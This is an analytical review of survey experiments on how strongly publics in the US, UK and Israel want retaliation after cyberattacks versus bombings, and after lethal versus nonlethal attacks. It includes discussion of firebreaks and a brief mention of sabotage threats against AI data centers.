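# Public demand for retaliation after cyberattacks and after lethal attacks

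## What the studies measure and why it matters

Public demand for retaliation is how strongly people say they want their government to strike back after an attack on their country. Political scientists usually measure it by describing a hypothetical attack to survey respondents and asking what response they would support. Some ask for an answer on a scale from strong opposition to strong support. Others offer a list of responses, such as a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions and air strikes. Over the past decade, many of these studies have compared cyberattacks with bombings and missile strikes, and attacks that kill people with attacks that destroy only property, money or data.

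The Stuxnet malware wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, with no reported deaths. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) describes it as a joint US-Israeli operation. In a hypothetical second attack, an aircraft bombs the same hall, destroys the same centrifuges and kills ten technicians. The comparison is between what the Iranian public would want its government to do after each attack.

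A deadly airstrike may well provoke more public demand for retaliation than a malware attack that kills no one. But the two attacks differ in whether people died, whether the attack came by air or through computers, and how easily it can be traced. An aircraft is easier to trace than a piece of code, so the public would probably know whom to blame for the airstrike much sooner. A pollster who asked only about these two attacks could not tell which difference affected the answers.

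### Terms

A cyberattack is an attack through computer systems, whether its effects are digital or physical. Stuxnet counts as one even though it damaged physical equipment. A kinetic attack uses physical force, such as a bombing, a missile or drone strike, or arson. Casualty-free sabotage is deliberate damage to property, data or equipment that kills and injures no one. It can be either a cyberattack or a kinetic attack. Attribution means identifying who carried out an attack, with some degree of confidence.

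Retaliation can mean sanctions, a cyberattack in return or an air raid. A respondent can want the first and oppose the last, so it matters which of these a study asked about. Schneider (2018), in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, looked at support for retaliatory air strikes, and a respondent who rejects those may still want another form of retaliation.

Retaliation does not always amount to escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues, 2008), a study for the US research organization RAND, defined escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A reply in kind may not cross such a threshold. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition and points out that the two sides may not agree on where the thresholds lie, so one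 side can cross the other's without knowing it. Its checklist for judging how risky a US action would be includes whether the action would cause casualties on the rival's side and so create a political urge to escalate.

In strategy, a firebreak is a line between kinds of weapon that people are reluctant to cross, whatever the damage done. The term is used mainly in the debate over nuclear weapons. Sugden (2021), in *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare*, quotes Alain Enthoven, a US defense official who argued in 1963 that both sides in a war could recognize the line between nuclear and non-nuclear weapons, and that there was no other obvious place to stop beyond it. Sugden also applies the term more widely, for example to the line between a country's homeland and the territory outside it. The surveys test, among other things, whether a firebreak also separates cyber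 weapons from kinetic ones.

### Four kinds of attack

Crossing two of the three differences between Stuxnet and the imaginary bomb, the means of attack and whether anyone died, gives a table with four cells. Schneider's slides use a larger grid of nine scenarios, which crosses three means of attacking a US power plant (cyber, conventional, nuclear) with three effects (economic damage, loss of life, nuclear fallout).

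| | Kills people | Kills no one |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattack** | Malware opens a dam's gates and the flood drowns people. *Data center:* malware disables the cooling, and a technician dies in the fire that follows. | Malware halts a stock exchange, or wrecks centrifuges. *Data center:* malware burns out servers, or corrupts or erases an AI model in training. |
| **Kinetic attack** | A bomb hits an occupied office. *Data center:* a missile strikes during a shift. | An arsonist burns an empty warehouse. *Data center:* a drone destroys a substation or a cooling plant with nobody near it. |

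An insider attack can fall in either row. An employee who smashes a rack of servers commits a kinetic attack, and one who loads malware onto the servers commits a cyberattack. Stealing a model without damaging anything is espionage and falls outside the table. The column depends on the outcome, not the attacker's intent, so a fire meant for an empty building belongs in the left column if it kills a guard.

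Reading along a row gives the lethality effect, the extra demand for retaliation when an attack kills people compared with a similar attack that does not. Reading down a column gives the means effect, the difference in demand between a cyberattack and a kinetic attack with the same consequences. Write D for the average demand in a cell. Then for kinetic attacks

lethality effect = D(kinetic, deaths) − D(kinetic, no deaths)

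and for attacks without deaths

means effect = D(kinetic, no deaths) − D(cyber, no deaths).

Each row has its own lethality effect and each column its own means effect, and the two effects of each kind may differ. Deaths might increase demand for retaliation more after a bombing than after a hack, or the reverse. Stuxnet and the imaginary bomb are on the diagonal, so they differ in both means and lethality, and comparing them mixes the two effects. Attribution would add a third dimension, so a researcher who wants to isolate these effects has to name the attacker in every cell, with the same confidence.

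The right-hand column includes very different events. A stock exchange losing a week of trading and a data center burning down may cost the same but look nothing alike, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

### How the studies work

In a survey experiment, each respondent reads one randomly assigned version of a scenario, and the versions are identical except for the feature under study. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, temper and everything else. If the group that read about ten deaths wants a harsher reply than the group that read about none, the deaths are the likely reason. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, writing in Good Authority, described a question of this type, which was whether it matters to Americans if an attack came online, by air or with a nuclear weapon when casualties or financial losses are the same.

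The main weakness of these studies is that respondents fill in details the scenario leaves out. Someone who reads "cyberattack" may picture a smaller loss, a quicker repair or an uncertain culprit. A careful scenario prevents such guesses by stating the damage, the death toll and the attacker. Without these details, researchers may attribute an effect to the means of attack when it comes from respondents' assumptions about damage or blame.

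A second limit, which applies to everything that follows, is that randomization supports conclusions about the difference between groups but not about the level of demand in either. Suppose 70% of people who read about a lethal bombing support air strikes, compared with 50% of those who read about a bombing without deaths. The lethality effect is 20 points, the same as if the shares were 30% and 10%. But half the public wants air strikes after a nonlethal attack in the first case, and only one person in ten does in the second. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study reports only the effect. Researchers can also report the levels, but these depend on the question wording, the sample, the response options and the fact that respondents don't have to live with a war. These problems affect any claim that an attack would draw "little" retaliation, because that is a claim about a level.

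A conjoint experiment varies many features of a scenario at once. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), researchers there asked 2,025 participants questions of roughly this kind. In a typical question, intelligence might be 70% certain that China had carried out a cyberattack on the United States in one situation, and 40% certain that the United Kingdom had in the other. The means of retaliation and the chance of escalation also varied, and participants said which course they preferred. In a full conjoint design, a computer draws each feature at random, so the analyst can estimate the effect of certainty by comparing, say, all situations with 70% certainty against all those with 40%, averaging over the other features.

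A conjoint experiment is good at ranking considerations, which a single-feature survey cannot do, but it is worse at measuring overall support for retaliation. If respondents must pick one of two options, exactly half of all options are chosen, regardless of how much anyone wants to retaliate. Offering a choice to do nothing partly fixes this. The averages also include every combination of features the computer generated, even those no intelligence service would report.

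In a wargame, players take the roles of officials in a developing crisis, debate the options and commit to a move, while the organizers record what they chose and often why. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a cyber-nuclear game with 580 players as a quasi-experiment, comparing groups that played under different conditions but without all the control of a true experiment. A game can reveal things a questionnaire misses, such as an option that every team discusses and then drops, or a fear of what the other side will do next. But players usually decide as a group, so a game yields far fewer independent decisions than it has players. Players also tend to come from the organizers' professional circles, and they know the crisis ends with the session. Researchers can learn little about what the public wants from a game with military officers, or about what officers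 would advise from a survey of the public.

### Damage or weapon

Scholars disagree about what should determine the response to an attack, and about what does. Farrell and Glaser (2017), in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*, describe one position, the effects-based view, which holds that states care about how much damage an attack does and hardly at all about how the attacker did it. If an adversary disables a dam and floods a valley, the victims lose the same homes whether the adversary used code or explosives. Farrell and Glaser think US cyber strategy implicitly rests on this logic, since the United States reserves the right to answer a cyberattack by any appropriate instrument. Kliem (2017), in *You can't cyber in here, this is the War Room!*, describes a growing consensus among international lawyers that the effects of a cyberattack should decide whether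 it counts as a use of force under the UN Charter, and argues against that view.

On the rival, means-based view, the kind of weapon matters in itself. Nuclear weapons are the model case. Farrell and Glaser note that the United States can build a nuclear weapon that would do less damage than its largest conventional explosives, and states would still treat its use as different in kind. In Sugden's summary, Kreps and Schneider associate this view with Nina Tannenwald's account of the "nuclear taboo", in which countries refrain from nuclear use because they share a belief that it is wrong, and not only because they fear retaliation. Applied to cyberattacks, the means-based view treats cyber weapons as a class of their own. *The Damoclean sword of offensive cyber* likens the difference between cyber and kinetic weapons to the difference between nuclear and conventional ones, though cyber weapons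 might seem milder than kinetic weapons rather than worse.

When the damage is equal, the effects-based view predicts no gap between the table's rows, while the means-based view still predicts one. Neither view by itself implies that deaths count for more than money. Someone who holds the effects-based view could think that enough burned property is as bad as a death.

Farrell and Glaser supply the best argument against their own starting point, that attacks should be compared by their effects. Suppose that a cyberattack shuts the New York Stock Exchange for weeks, and the United States responds by bombing the business district of the attacker's capital, destroying property worth the same amount and hurting nobody. Judged by effects, the bombing only matches the cyberattack. But their intuition is that it would be a substantial escalation, and they expect other states to share that view.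 Yet they doubt that there is a general line between cyber and kinetic attacks, because a physical strike in reply to a cyberattack on a military system does not seem escalatory to them. They suggest narrower distinctions that people might draw: between physical and non-physical damage, visible and hidden losses, military and civilian targets, and lethal and non-lethal attacks. They think that very costly physical damage might count as less escalatory than a less costly attack that kills someone, whether the attacks are cyber or kinetic.

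Applying this argument to survey research requires caution. Farrell and Glaser ask how governments would interpret a retaliatory strike, whereas most surveys ask citizens of the attacked country what they want. A gap between the rows also does not prove the means-based view, because respondents may ask for a milder response to a cyberattack on purely effects-based grounds. They may doubt that hackers can do much harm, or believe, as Farrell and Glaser argue, that the damage from a cyberattack is harder to predict than the damage from a bomb.

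### Why public demand might matter

Public demand for retaliation matters because leaders will choose a response with public sentiment in mind, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), a report on one of the surveys. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, call the public a relevant but often overlooked actor for a similar reason. *Responding to Uncertainty* cites several studies for the view that public support can encourage a government to enter a conflict and public opposition can restrain it. Farrell and Glaser describe how the pressure might differ by type of attack, since a government that ignores a physical strike looks weak and invites criticism at home, while after a cyberattack it can act as though it does not know who was responsible. Surveys cannot settle whether leaders in fact follow public demand. Public demand also matters for the security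 of AI data centers, the buildings full of processors on which companies train and run AI models, because some strategists have proposed that states deter rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Such a threat is easier to believe if sabotage that kills nobody brings little retaliation. For that to hold, demand after nonlethal attacks (the right-hand column) has to be low in absolute terms, in whichever row the saboteur chooses. A large difference in demand between lethal and nonlethal attacks would not be enough to show this.

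## How much deaths add to the demand for retaliation

In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) covered all four cells of the table with a single set of scenarios. They randomly assigned 1,848 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel to watch one of four staged television news reports about an attack on a railway, or no report. Everyone then answered questions about how their government should respond to an attack on the country's soil.

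In two of the reports, a train derailment killed seven passengers and injured ten. A cyberattack caused the derailment in one version and a conventional terrorist attack in the other. In the remaining reports, attackers targeted the railway's headquarters and stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards, again by cyber means in one version and conventional means in the other. The same presenter read the news in every country, under the logo of NBC News, Sky News or Israel's Channel 2, and only details such as city and rail company names changed.

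The researchers started with six questions about possible responses, from freezing the attackers' bank accounts to missile strikes, with answers from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely). After a factor analysis separated military from diplomatic responses, they kept only four questions, which asked about cyber and missile strikes on military and civilian targets. The score therefore measures support for strikes, and a respondent who wanted harsh sanctions but no cyber or missile strikes would get the lowest possible score.

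Average support for strikes, with the three countries combined, was as follows.

| | Derailment, seven dead | Card theft, no deaths | Lethality effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kinetic attack** | 3.42 | 3.23 | 0.19 |
| **Cyberattack** | 3.26 | 3.02 | 0.24 |
| **Means effect** | 0.16 | 0.21 | |

People who watched no report averaged 3.33.

Deaths add 0.19 points after a kinetic attack and 0.24 after a cyberattack, on a scale that is five points wide. The p-values in the study's regressions imply that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the deaths move the average by roughly a seventh of a standard deviation in the kinetic pair and a sixth in the cyber pair. For comparison, a one-point step to the right on a seven-point scale of political views goes with about 0.25 more support for strikes, which is slightly more than seven deaths add. Women scored 0.38 lower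 than men. (Nobody can randomize politics or gender, so these two are correlations.)

The differences between countries are much larger than the lethality effect. Israelis who watched hackers steal from credit cards averaged 3.64, compared with 2.80 for British respondents who watched the deadly conventional attack. The Israeli sample leaned further right than the other two, which probably explains part of the difference.

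According to the paper, only lethal cyber terrorism "triggers strong support for retaliation", but average support after the lethal cyberattack was 3.26, below the scale's midpoint of 3.5. In every condition, including the thefts and the derailments, Israelis averaged above the midpoint and Americans and Britons averaged below it.

### Is the threshold specific to cyberattacks?

Shandler and colleagues conclude that cyberattacks have a lethality threshold, meaning that the public responds to a cyberattack as it would to conventional terrorism once the cyberattack kills someone, while conventional terrorism draws that response even without deaths. If that were right, the means effect should be close to zero when people die, and deaths should matter much more in the cyber row than in the kinetic row. In the table, the means effect is 0.16 with deaths and 0.21 without, and the lethality effect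 is 0.24 for cyberattacks and 0.19 for kinetic ones, a difference of 0.05 in each case.

The threshold reading rests mainly on which comparisons were statistically significant. The researchers compared support for retaliation after other attacks with support after the lethal conventional attack, controlling for politics, age, gender and a few other traits. Support was 0.172 lower after the non-lethal conventional attack (p = 0.048) and 0.153 lower after the lethal cyberattack (p = 0.079). Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so only the first gap counts as significant. But the two gaps are almost the same size, so it would be a mistake to treat one as real and the other as zero.

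A more direct check is to add the two reductions in support. Without a threshold effect, support for retaliating against a non-lethal cyberattack should be 0.153 + 0.172 = 0.325 below the reference. It is actually 0.393 below, which is 0.068 more than predicted. The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.09 for each gap and therefore about 0.12 for a difference between two gaps, so 0.068 could easily be due to chance. The data can't rule out a real threshold effect of 0.2 or even 0.3 points, but they give little reason to believe in one.

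The simpler account is that deaths add about 0.2 points to the demand for retaliation whether the attack is cyber or kinetic, and that a kinetic attack draws about 0.2 points more than a cyberattack whether or not anyone dies. When the researchers pooled the conditions, they estimated 0.208 for deaths and 0.187 for the means of attack. They come close to this account when they write that non-lethal cyber terrorism has two deficits, the lack of a conventional form and the lack of a lethal outcome. The lower demand for retaliation after cyberattacks is also consistent with Kreps and Schneider's 2019 findings on attacks with equal effects.

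In the US sample, none of the comparisons with the lethal conventional attack was significant. The researchers suggest that Israelis can more easily picture an enemy to strike and that appetite for force varies between countries, but sample size may be a better explanation. With about 120 Americans in each condition, a gap had to reach roughly 0.3 points to be significant, and the effects in the pooled data are smaller than that. In the raw averages, deaths added 0.14 points after a kinetic attack and 0.29 after a cyberattack among Americans, 0.27 and 0.15 in Britain, and 0.16 and 0.34 in Israel. Deaths raised the average in all six comparisons, which would happen by chance once in 64 tries if they made no difference. Deaths therefore probably increase the demand for retaliation in all three countries, though this experiment can't show whether the effect is larger in one than in another.

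### What differed besides the deaths

Unlike the card theft, the derailment kills and injures people, wrecks a train and is visibly violent. Whoever caused it also seems to want to hurt people, whereas the thief seems to want money. Any of these differences could account for the 0.2 points. Shandler and colleagues suggest that respondents may have associated the non-lethal cyberattack with crime, which would explain the weak demand for strikes against whoever did it. To isolate the effect of the deaths, an experiment would have to describe the derailment of an empty freight train in one version and a full passenger train in the other.

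The non-lethal attacks in the experiment destroyed nothing, so none of them was casualty-free sabotage as this report defines the term. If destroying equipment increases the demand for strikes by itself, the demand after an explosion in an empty building would be higher than the 3.02 to 3.23 that followed the thefts, and closer to the demand after a deadly attack. If it doesn't, the thefts are a reasonable stand-in for casualty-free sabotage. The experiment didn't test which is true.

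A smaller problem is that some respondents may have found the story odd, since it is hard to picture how a conventional terrorist attack on a headquarters leads to theft from passengers' credit cards. Also, in describing their design, the researchers mention an unidentified perpetrator for the two cyber versions but not for the kinetic ones. If the news reports differed in the same way, part of the means effect comes from doubt about the culprit. This would not affect the lethality effect, since the culprit is unidentified in both cyberattacks.

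The group that watched no report averaged 3.33 in its demand for retaliation, higher than every group except the one that saw the lethal conventional attack. The researchers explain that these people still had to say how their country should respond to an attack, so they had to imagine one. A follow-up experiment with 737 new respondents found that people in this position do imagine an attack with many casualties.

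People in the no-report group were therefore responding to an unspecified attack, and they responded about as strongly as people do to a deadly one. Compared with that group, the report of the cyber theft lowered support for strikes by 0.31 points. A general poll question about how to answer "an attack" may overstate the demand for retaliation after an attack that everyone knows killed nobody. Because the no-report group was also responding to an attack, this experiment has no baseline without one, which matters for the finding about anger.

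### Air strikes after a meltdown

Deaths made a far larger difference in an earlier experiment by Kreps and Das, who asked 2,000 Americans about a cyberattack by Russia. They recruited the respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one version, the attackers hit several banks, and hundreds of Americans lost $3 billion in savings or thousands lost $30 billion. In the other, they caused core meltdowns at several nuclear power plants, and hundreds or thousands of Americans died of radiation sickness. The scenario also varied how sure US intelligence was that Russia was responsible and whether both parties supported that judgment. Kreps and Das asked about four responses: gathering more information, economic sanctions, a similar cyberattack in return, and air strikes.

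Support for air strikes was about 32 percentage points higher when Americans died. Raising the number of victims from hundreds to thousands, with the sums of money scaled up to match, added almost 4 points, which just missed statistical significance. Bipartisan support for the intelligence judgment added about 6 points, and greater certainty about Russia's role had no measurable effect. Democrats were more hostile to Russia than Republicans were, but the parties did not differ significantly on air strikes.

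Across all versions, about a third of respondents supported air strikes (36% of Republicans, 31% of independents and 33% of Democrats). If half the sample read about the banks and half about the meltdowns, the 32-point gap between the two groups implies that roughly 17% wanted air strikes after the theft and 49% after the deaths. So even after a cyberattack that killed hundreds or thousands of Americans, only about half wanted to bomb Russia. Some respondents cited the risk of escalation with a nuclear power to explain their answers.

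Deaths did not affect support for the milder responses, which were sanctions and a cyberattack in return. Among Democrats, 90% supported sanctions, as did 81% of Republicans and 76% of independents. Since deaths made no difference, about eight in ten respondents must also have wanted sanctions after the bank theft. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, likewise found American support for retaliation in kind against cyberattacks.

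In standard deviations, the lethality effect on air strikes is about 0.7, four or five times as large as the one in the railway experiment. Several differences between the two designs could account for this:

- Kreps and Das asked about air strikes alone. The railway score averages missile strikes with cyber strikes, and if deaths do not change the demand for a cyber reply, as Kreps and Das found, averaging the two would shrink the effect.
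- The death toll was in the hundreds or thousands in one case and seven in the other.
- Respondents in the American study knew whom they would be bombing.

We would need a new experiment to tell which of these three matters most. My guess is that the choice of response explains a large part of the gap, because it is the only one supported by direct evidence.

Neither experiment separates the effect of deaths from the effect of physical destruction. A meltdown contaminates land and frightens people in a way that a bank theft does not, and Kreps and Das concede that such differences were nearly inevitable in an experiment that tested fatalities. At the end of their paper, they ask how the public would respond to cyberattacks that physically damage infrastructure but kill few or no people. The railway experiment did not test this case either.

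### Anger

Shandler and colleagues also proposed anger as the reason attacks make people want strikes. Earlier research had linked fear to support for precautions such as surveillance and to caution about military action, and anger to a wish to punish. To explain why people would want to punish an attacker nobody has identified, the researchers use the theory of vicarious retribution, which holds that angry people become more punitive in general and may turn on groups that merely resemble the culprit.

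They measured anger with four questions, again on a scale from 1 to 6. It averaged 1.36 among people who saw no report, 1.82 after the cyber theft, 2.17 after the conventional theft, 2.21 after the lethal cyberattack and 2.38 after the lethal conventional attack. They then ran a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of watching a report into a part that passes through anger and a part that does not. It has three steps:

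1. Estimate how much watching a report raises anger.
2. Estimate how much support for strikes rises with each point of anger, among people who saw the same thing.
3. Multiply the two numbers to get the indirect effect, the part that passes through anger.

| | Cyberattack vs no report | Conventional attack vs no report |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in anger | 0.658 | 0.910 |
| Extra support per point of anger | 0.153 | 0.120 |
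| Indirect effect through anger | 0.100 | 0.109 |
| Direct effect | −0.410 | −0.225 |
| Total effect | −0.309 | −0.115 |

The claim that anger links attacks to the demand for retaliation rests on the indirect effect, which is positive and statistically significant in both columns. The researchers found no such pathway when they replaced anger with anxiety or perceived threat, even though respondents reported more anxiety than anger in every condition.

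The total effect of watching a report, however, was to lower support for strikes compared with watching nothing, significantly so for cyberattacks. The researchers write that anger explains a substantial portion of the increased support after an attack, but support did not increase, because the comparison group had imagined something worse. The analysis supports a narrower claim, that the reports made people angrier and that angrier respondents wanted strikes more.

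The analysis also doesn't explain the lethality effect, because it compares people who saw any attack, whether a derailment or a theft, with people who saw none. Its numbers do allow a rough estimate, though. Deaths raised anger by 0.39 points in the cyber pair and 0.21 in the kinetic pair. Multiplying these increases by the extra support per point of anger gives 0.06 and 0.03 points of support, about a quarter of the lethality effect after a cyberattack and an eighth after a kinetic one. By this estimate, most of the extra demand after a deadly attack comes from something other than anger, such as a judgment that killing deserves a harsher response.

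Even that estimate assumes that anger causes support for strikes. The researchers randomized the news reports but could not randomize anger, and people who already favor force may be quicker to get angry. The researchers did test how strong a hidden factor like this would have to be to cancel their result, and judged that strength implausible.

Shandler, Gross and Canetti (2023), in *Cyberattacks, Psychological Distress, and Military Escalation*, pooled 18 of their group's experiments, with 6,020 respondents, to compare the distress caused by cyberattacks and by conventional attacks with the same outcome. They measured distress by combining anger, anxiety and perceived threat. Distress was 0.07 standard deviations lower after cyberattacks than after conventional attacks (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.00), and they concluded that the two kinds of attack are equally distressing. People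 who saw a cyberattack were 0.70 standard deviations more distressed than people who saw no attack.

They argue from this that even cyberattacks without physical damage create public pressure for military retaliation. In the railway experiment, however, people who watched the cyber theft were angrier and more anxious than people who watched nothing but wanted strikes less, so distress evidently does not translate directly into a demand for strikes. The pooled result is not independent support for the argument, because about a third of its respondents come from the railway experiment. It also gives no estimate of how much distress the deaths themselves add, because each comparison held the outcome constant.

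### What people call cyberterrorism

If respondents treated the card theft as a crime, that should affect which incidents they call terrorism. Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer (2023), in *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, tested this in a conjoint experiment in August 2020. They showed 3,036 people in the same three countries seven randomly generated incidents each and asked whether each one was cyberterrorism. The incidents varied in attacker, method, motive, target and outcome.

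The outcomes with the largest effect were not the most destructive ones. Compared with an attack that caused no casualties or property damage, the share of people who chose the label rose by:

- 9.0 points if the attackers stole and published sensitive data
- 5.4 points if the attack caused a major explosion
- 3.5 points if it caused a minor explosion
- 3.1 points if the attackers stole millions of dollars.

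The researchers had expected people to apply the label to physical destruction but not to financial theft. Theft of money did add least to the share, and an unknown attacker lowered it by 8.7 points compared with a foreign country. The cyber theft in the railway experiment involved both stolen money and an unknown attacker, which fits the suggestion that viewers saw it as a crime. The railway experiment therefore probably used one of the non-lethal cyberattacks least likely to provoke a demand for strikes.

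The high score for published data may partly reflect the question, which asked whether an incident was *cyber*terrorism. A data leak may seem more "cyber" than an explosion does. Describing an incident as "an attack" instead of "a cyberattack" lowered the share labeled cyberterrorism by 12.7 points. In the US sample, a major explosion added 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the data leak added 4.9. More importantly, none of the outcomes mentioned deaths, so the experiment cannot show how much a death toll adds to the label. Calling something terrorism is also not the same as wanting to retaliate for it, though Shandler and colleagues note that the label can activate counterterrorism powers and increase public fear and anger, so it could affect retaliation indirectly.

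### Later work

In the closest follow-up to the railway experiment, Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues ran survey experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. They again varied whether an attack was conventional or cyber and whether it was lethal, but measured support for government surveillance instead of retaliation. Between 2024 and 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the four-cell design with retaliation as the outcome. The estimate of 0.2 points therefore comes from one survey in October 2018, more than three years before the full-scale war in Ukraine and well before AI data centers became a subject of public argument.

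## Whether a cyberattack is judged more leniently than a bomb with the same effects

In the railway experiment, people wanted slightly weaker strikes after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with the same outcome, though doubt about who the hackers were may explain part of the gap. Kreps and Schneider ran an experiment to test directly whether the means of attack makes such a difference.

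### The firebreak experiment

Kreps and Schneider first described the experiment in Good Authority, amid rumors that the Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review would threaten a nuclear response to a major cyberattack on American infrastructure. They published the full study in 2019 as *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*. Almost 1,100 US citizens recruited on Mechanical Turk each read about a cyber, air or nuclear attack on critical infrastructure. In some versions the attack had heavy financial costs, in others it killed many people or spread radiation, and some versions were milder.

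When the attack killed thousands of Americans, the share willing to retaliate with air strikes was:

| Means of attack | Support for air strikes |
|---|---|
| Cyber | 42% |
| Conventional | 55% |
| Nuclear | 62% |

Support for air strikes was 13 percentage points lower after the cyberattack than after the conventional one, a drop of about a quarter. Kreps and Schneider describe their respondents as reluctant to use force after the cyberattack and "remarkably bellicose" after the other two attacks, but the percentages are less dramatic. Two in five respondents supported air strikes after the cyberattack, and 45% did not support them even after a conventional attack that killed thousands.

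The 13-point gap is also an imprecise estimate. Schneider's 2018 slides show a grid of nine scenarios that matches this experiment. If respondents were spread evenly over the nine scenarios, about 120 people read each one, and the gap between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 6 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from almost nothing to about 25 points. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the direction of the effect, because the researchers report a statistically significant difference between cyber and physical attacks.

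The gap is about 0.26 standard deviations, roughly twice the effect of the means of attack in the railway experiment (0.13). The two results are compatible given the sampling error.

### Less retaliation or a different kind

Kreps and Schneider's main figures measure support for air strikes, which are a reply in kind to a conventional attack but not to a cyberattack. Lower support for air strikes after a cyberattack could therefore mean that fewer people want to retaliate, or that some want to retaliate in another way. Suppose 60% of the public wants to retaliate after either attack. If all of them want to bomb after a bombing, but half of them would rather hack back after a hack, support for air strikes would be 60% after the bombing and 30% after the hack.

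A researcher could separate leniency toward cyberattacks from a preference for replying in kind by offering both a cyber strike and an air strike after each type of attack, and counting everyone who wants at least one of them. The railway experiment came closer to this because its score averaged support for cyber and missile strikes. The means of attack had a smaller effect in that experiment, as we'd expect if the preference for replying in kind explains part of the 13 points. The preference can't explain all the results, because air strikes were most popular after the nuclear attack, and they aren't a reply in kind to that either.

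Leal and Musgrave used a conjoint experiment to study which kinds of retaliation people support. In passages that The World quoted, they write that the public prefers cyber retaliation "but supports escalation only conditionally", and that support for harsher options rises nonlinearly with the perceived severity of the attack. Because all their hypothetical attacks were cyberattacks, the experiment can't show whether a bombing with the same damage would have drawn more support for retaliation. Most respondents in Kreps and Das's experiment wanted sanctions after a cyberattack even when nobody died, so the leniency mostly concerns military force.

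Some evidence goes against this reading. Marks (2019), in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, a Washington Post article about Kreps and Schneider's study, reported that many respondents would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack that did as much damage as an air strike. If so, respondents were not simply choosing to retaliate by hacking instead of bombing. But Marks gives no percentages, so most respondents could still have accepted a cyber reply.

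### Is it a firebreak?

Many people hesitate to answer a cyberattack with military force, but they hesitate less as the damage grows. The distinction between cyber and kinetic force therefore lowers support for military retaliation without acting as a firebreak, which would rule out bombing whatever the damage. In Kreps and Schneider's experiment, 42% of respondents were willing to answer a cyberattack with bombs. In Kreps and Das's, far more people supported air strikes when the cyberattack killed people than when it stole money. Leal and Musgrave found no "bright line" between severe and less severe attacks.

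*Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider 2019) lists features that make a threshold strong, such as a long precedent (as with the non-use of nuclear weapons), agreed definitions, direct rather than cascading effects, and overt action. Cyberattacks fall short on most of these, because governments disagree about what counts as one, the harm is often indirect, and attackers usually hide. Schneider places cyber operations with purely virtual effects low on the escalation ladder, alongside sanctions and diplomacy, but is uncertain where violent ones belong.

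She also describes a dilemma for US strategy. The United States wants one threshold that keeps its own routine cyber operations from provoking violence, and a higher one that deters others from large cyberattacks on Americans. Public leniency about cyberattacks helps the first aim and hurts the second. According to Kreps and Schneider, Americans would see nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack as excessive, which makes the threat of it hard to believe. Schneider writes in Good Authority's *Are cyber operations a U.S. retaliatory option* that American cyber strikes are hard to detect and trace, which makes them less likely to escalate a conflict but also worse at sending a warning.

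### Which weapons people would use themselves

A person might react mildly to a cyberattack on their own country and still object to their government launching one, so we can't infer from the means effect which weapons people want to use. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) studied those preferences in *Too brutal for war*, using a conjoint experiment on 1,046 American adults in January 2023.

Participants read that Japan, a US ally, was in conflict with China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea. They considered possible American strikes on a Chinese or Russian factory that was making weapons for warships in the area. Each strike used one of six types of weapon, had a 65% or 95% chance of success, and would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Participants saw 20 strikes in pairs. They chose one strike from each pair and rated every strike on a five-point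 scale from strong disapproval to strong approval.

The researchers' regression results give the approval of each weapon relative to a conventional strike that kills equally many people:

| Weapon | Some deaths | Many deaths | Massive deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Cluster munitions | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.21 |
| Chemical | −0.83 | −0.77 | −0.59 |
| Biological | −0.90 | −0.80 | −0.57 |
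| Nuclear | −1.11 | −0.91 | −0.70 |

The approval ratings in Allison and colleagues' study are weak evidence for their claim that Americans significantly prefer cyber weapons to every alternative, though the claim may hold for the choices between pairs. Averaged over the three death tolls, approval was 0.06 points higher for cyber strikes than for conventional ones (p ≈ 0.08). Going from "some" to "massive" deaths lowered approval by 0.57 points, more than nine times that difference.

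The small lead also comes entirely from strikes with the lowest death toll. People may like cyber weapons because they think of them as bloodless, so the advantage disappears once the scenario says that many people will die. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the drop from 0.17 to 0.01 falls just short of statistical significance.

The nuclear row shows a firebreak. When participants could choose between a nuclear strike with a high chance of success and a non-nuclear strike with a more moderate chance, they picked the non-nuclear one 76% of the time. There is no comparable gap between cyber and conventional weapons. Fear of a counterattack doesn't seem to explain the ranking, since participants thought China was about equally likely to hit back after a conventional strike (87.1%) and a chemical one (87.6%).

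This experiment provides little evidence about demand for retaliation, because nobody had attacked the United States and the experiment measured approval of the strikes themselves rather than a wish to punish someone. But it suggests that the leniency in Kreps and Schneider's results isn't part of a general view that cyber weapons are fundamentally different from other weapons. When Americans consider using the weapons, they rate a cyber strike and a conventional strike that kill the same number of people almost equally.

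### Why people might be more lenient

Hedgecock and Sukin write in *Responding to Uncertainty* that it is unclear why the public is less willing to retaliate against cyberattacks, and that many surveys do not address the mechanism. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some better supported than others.

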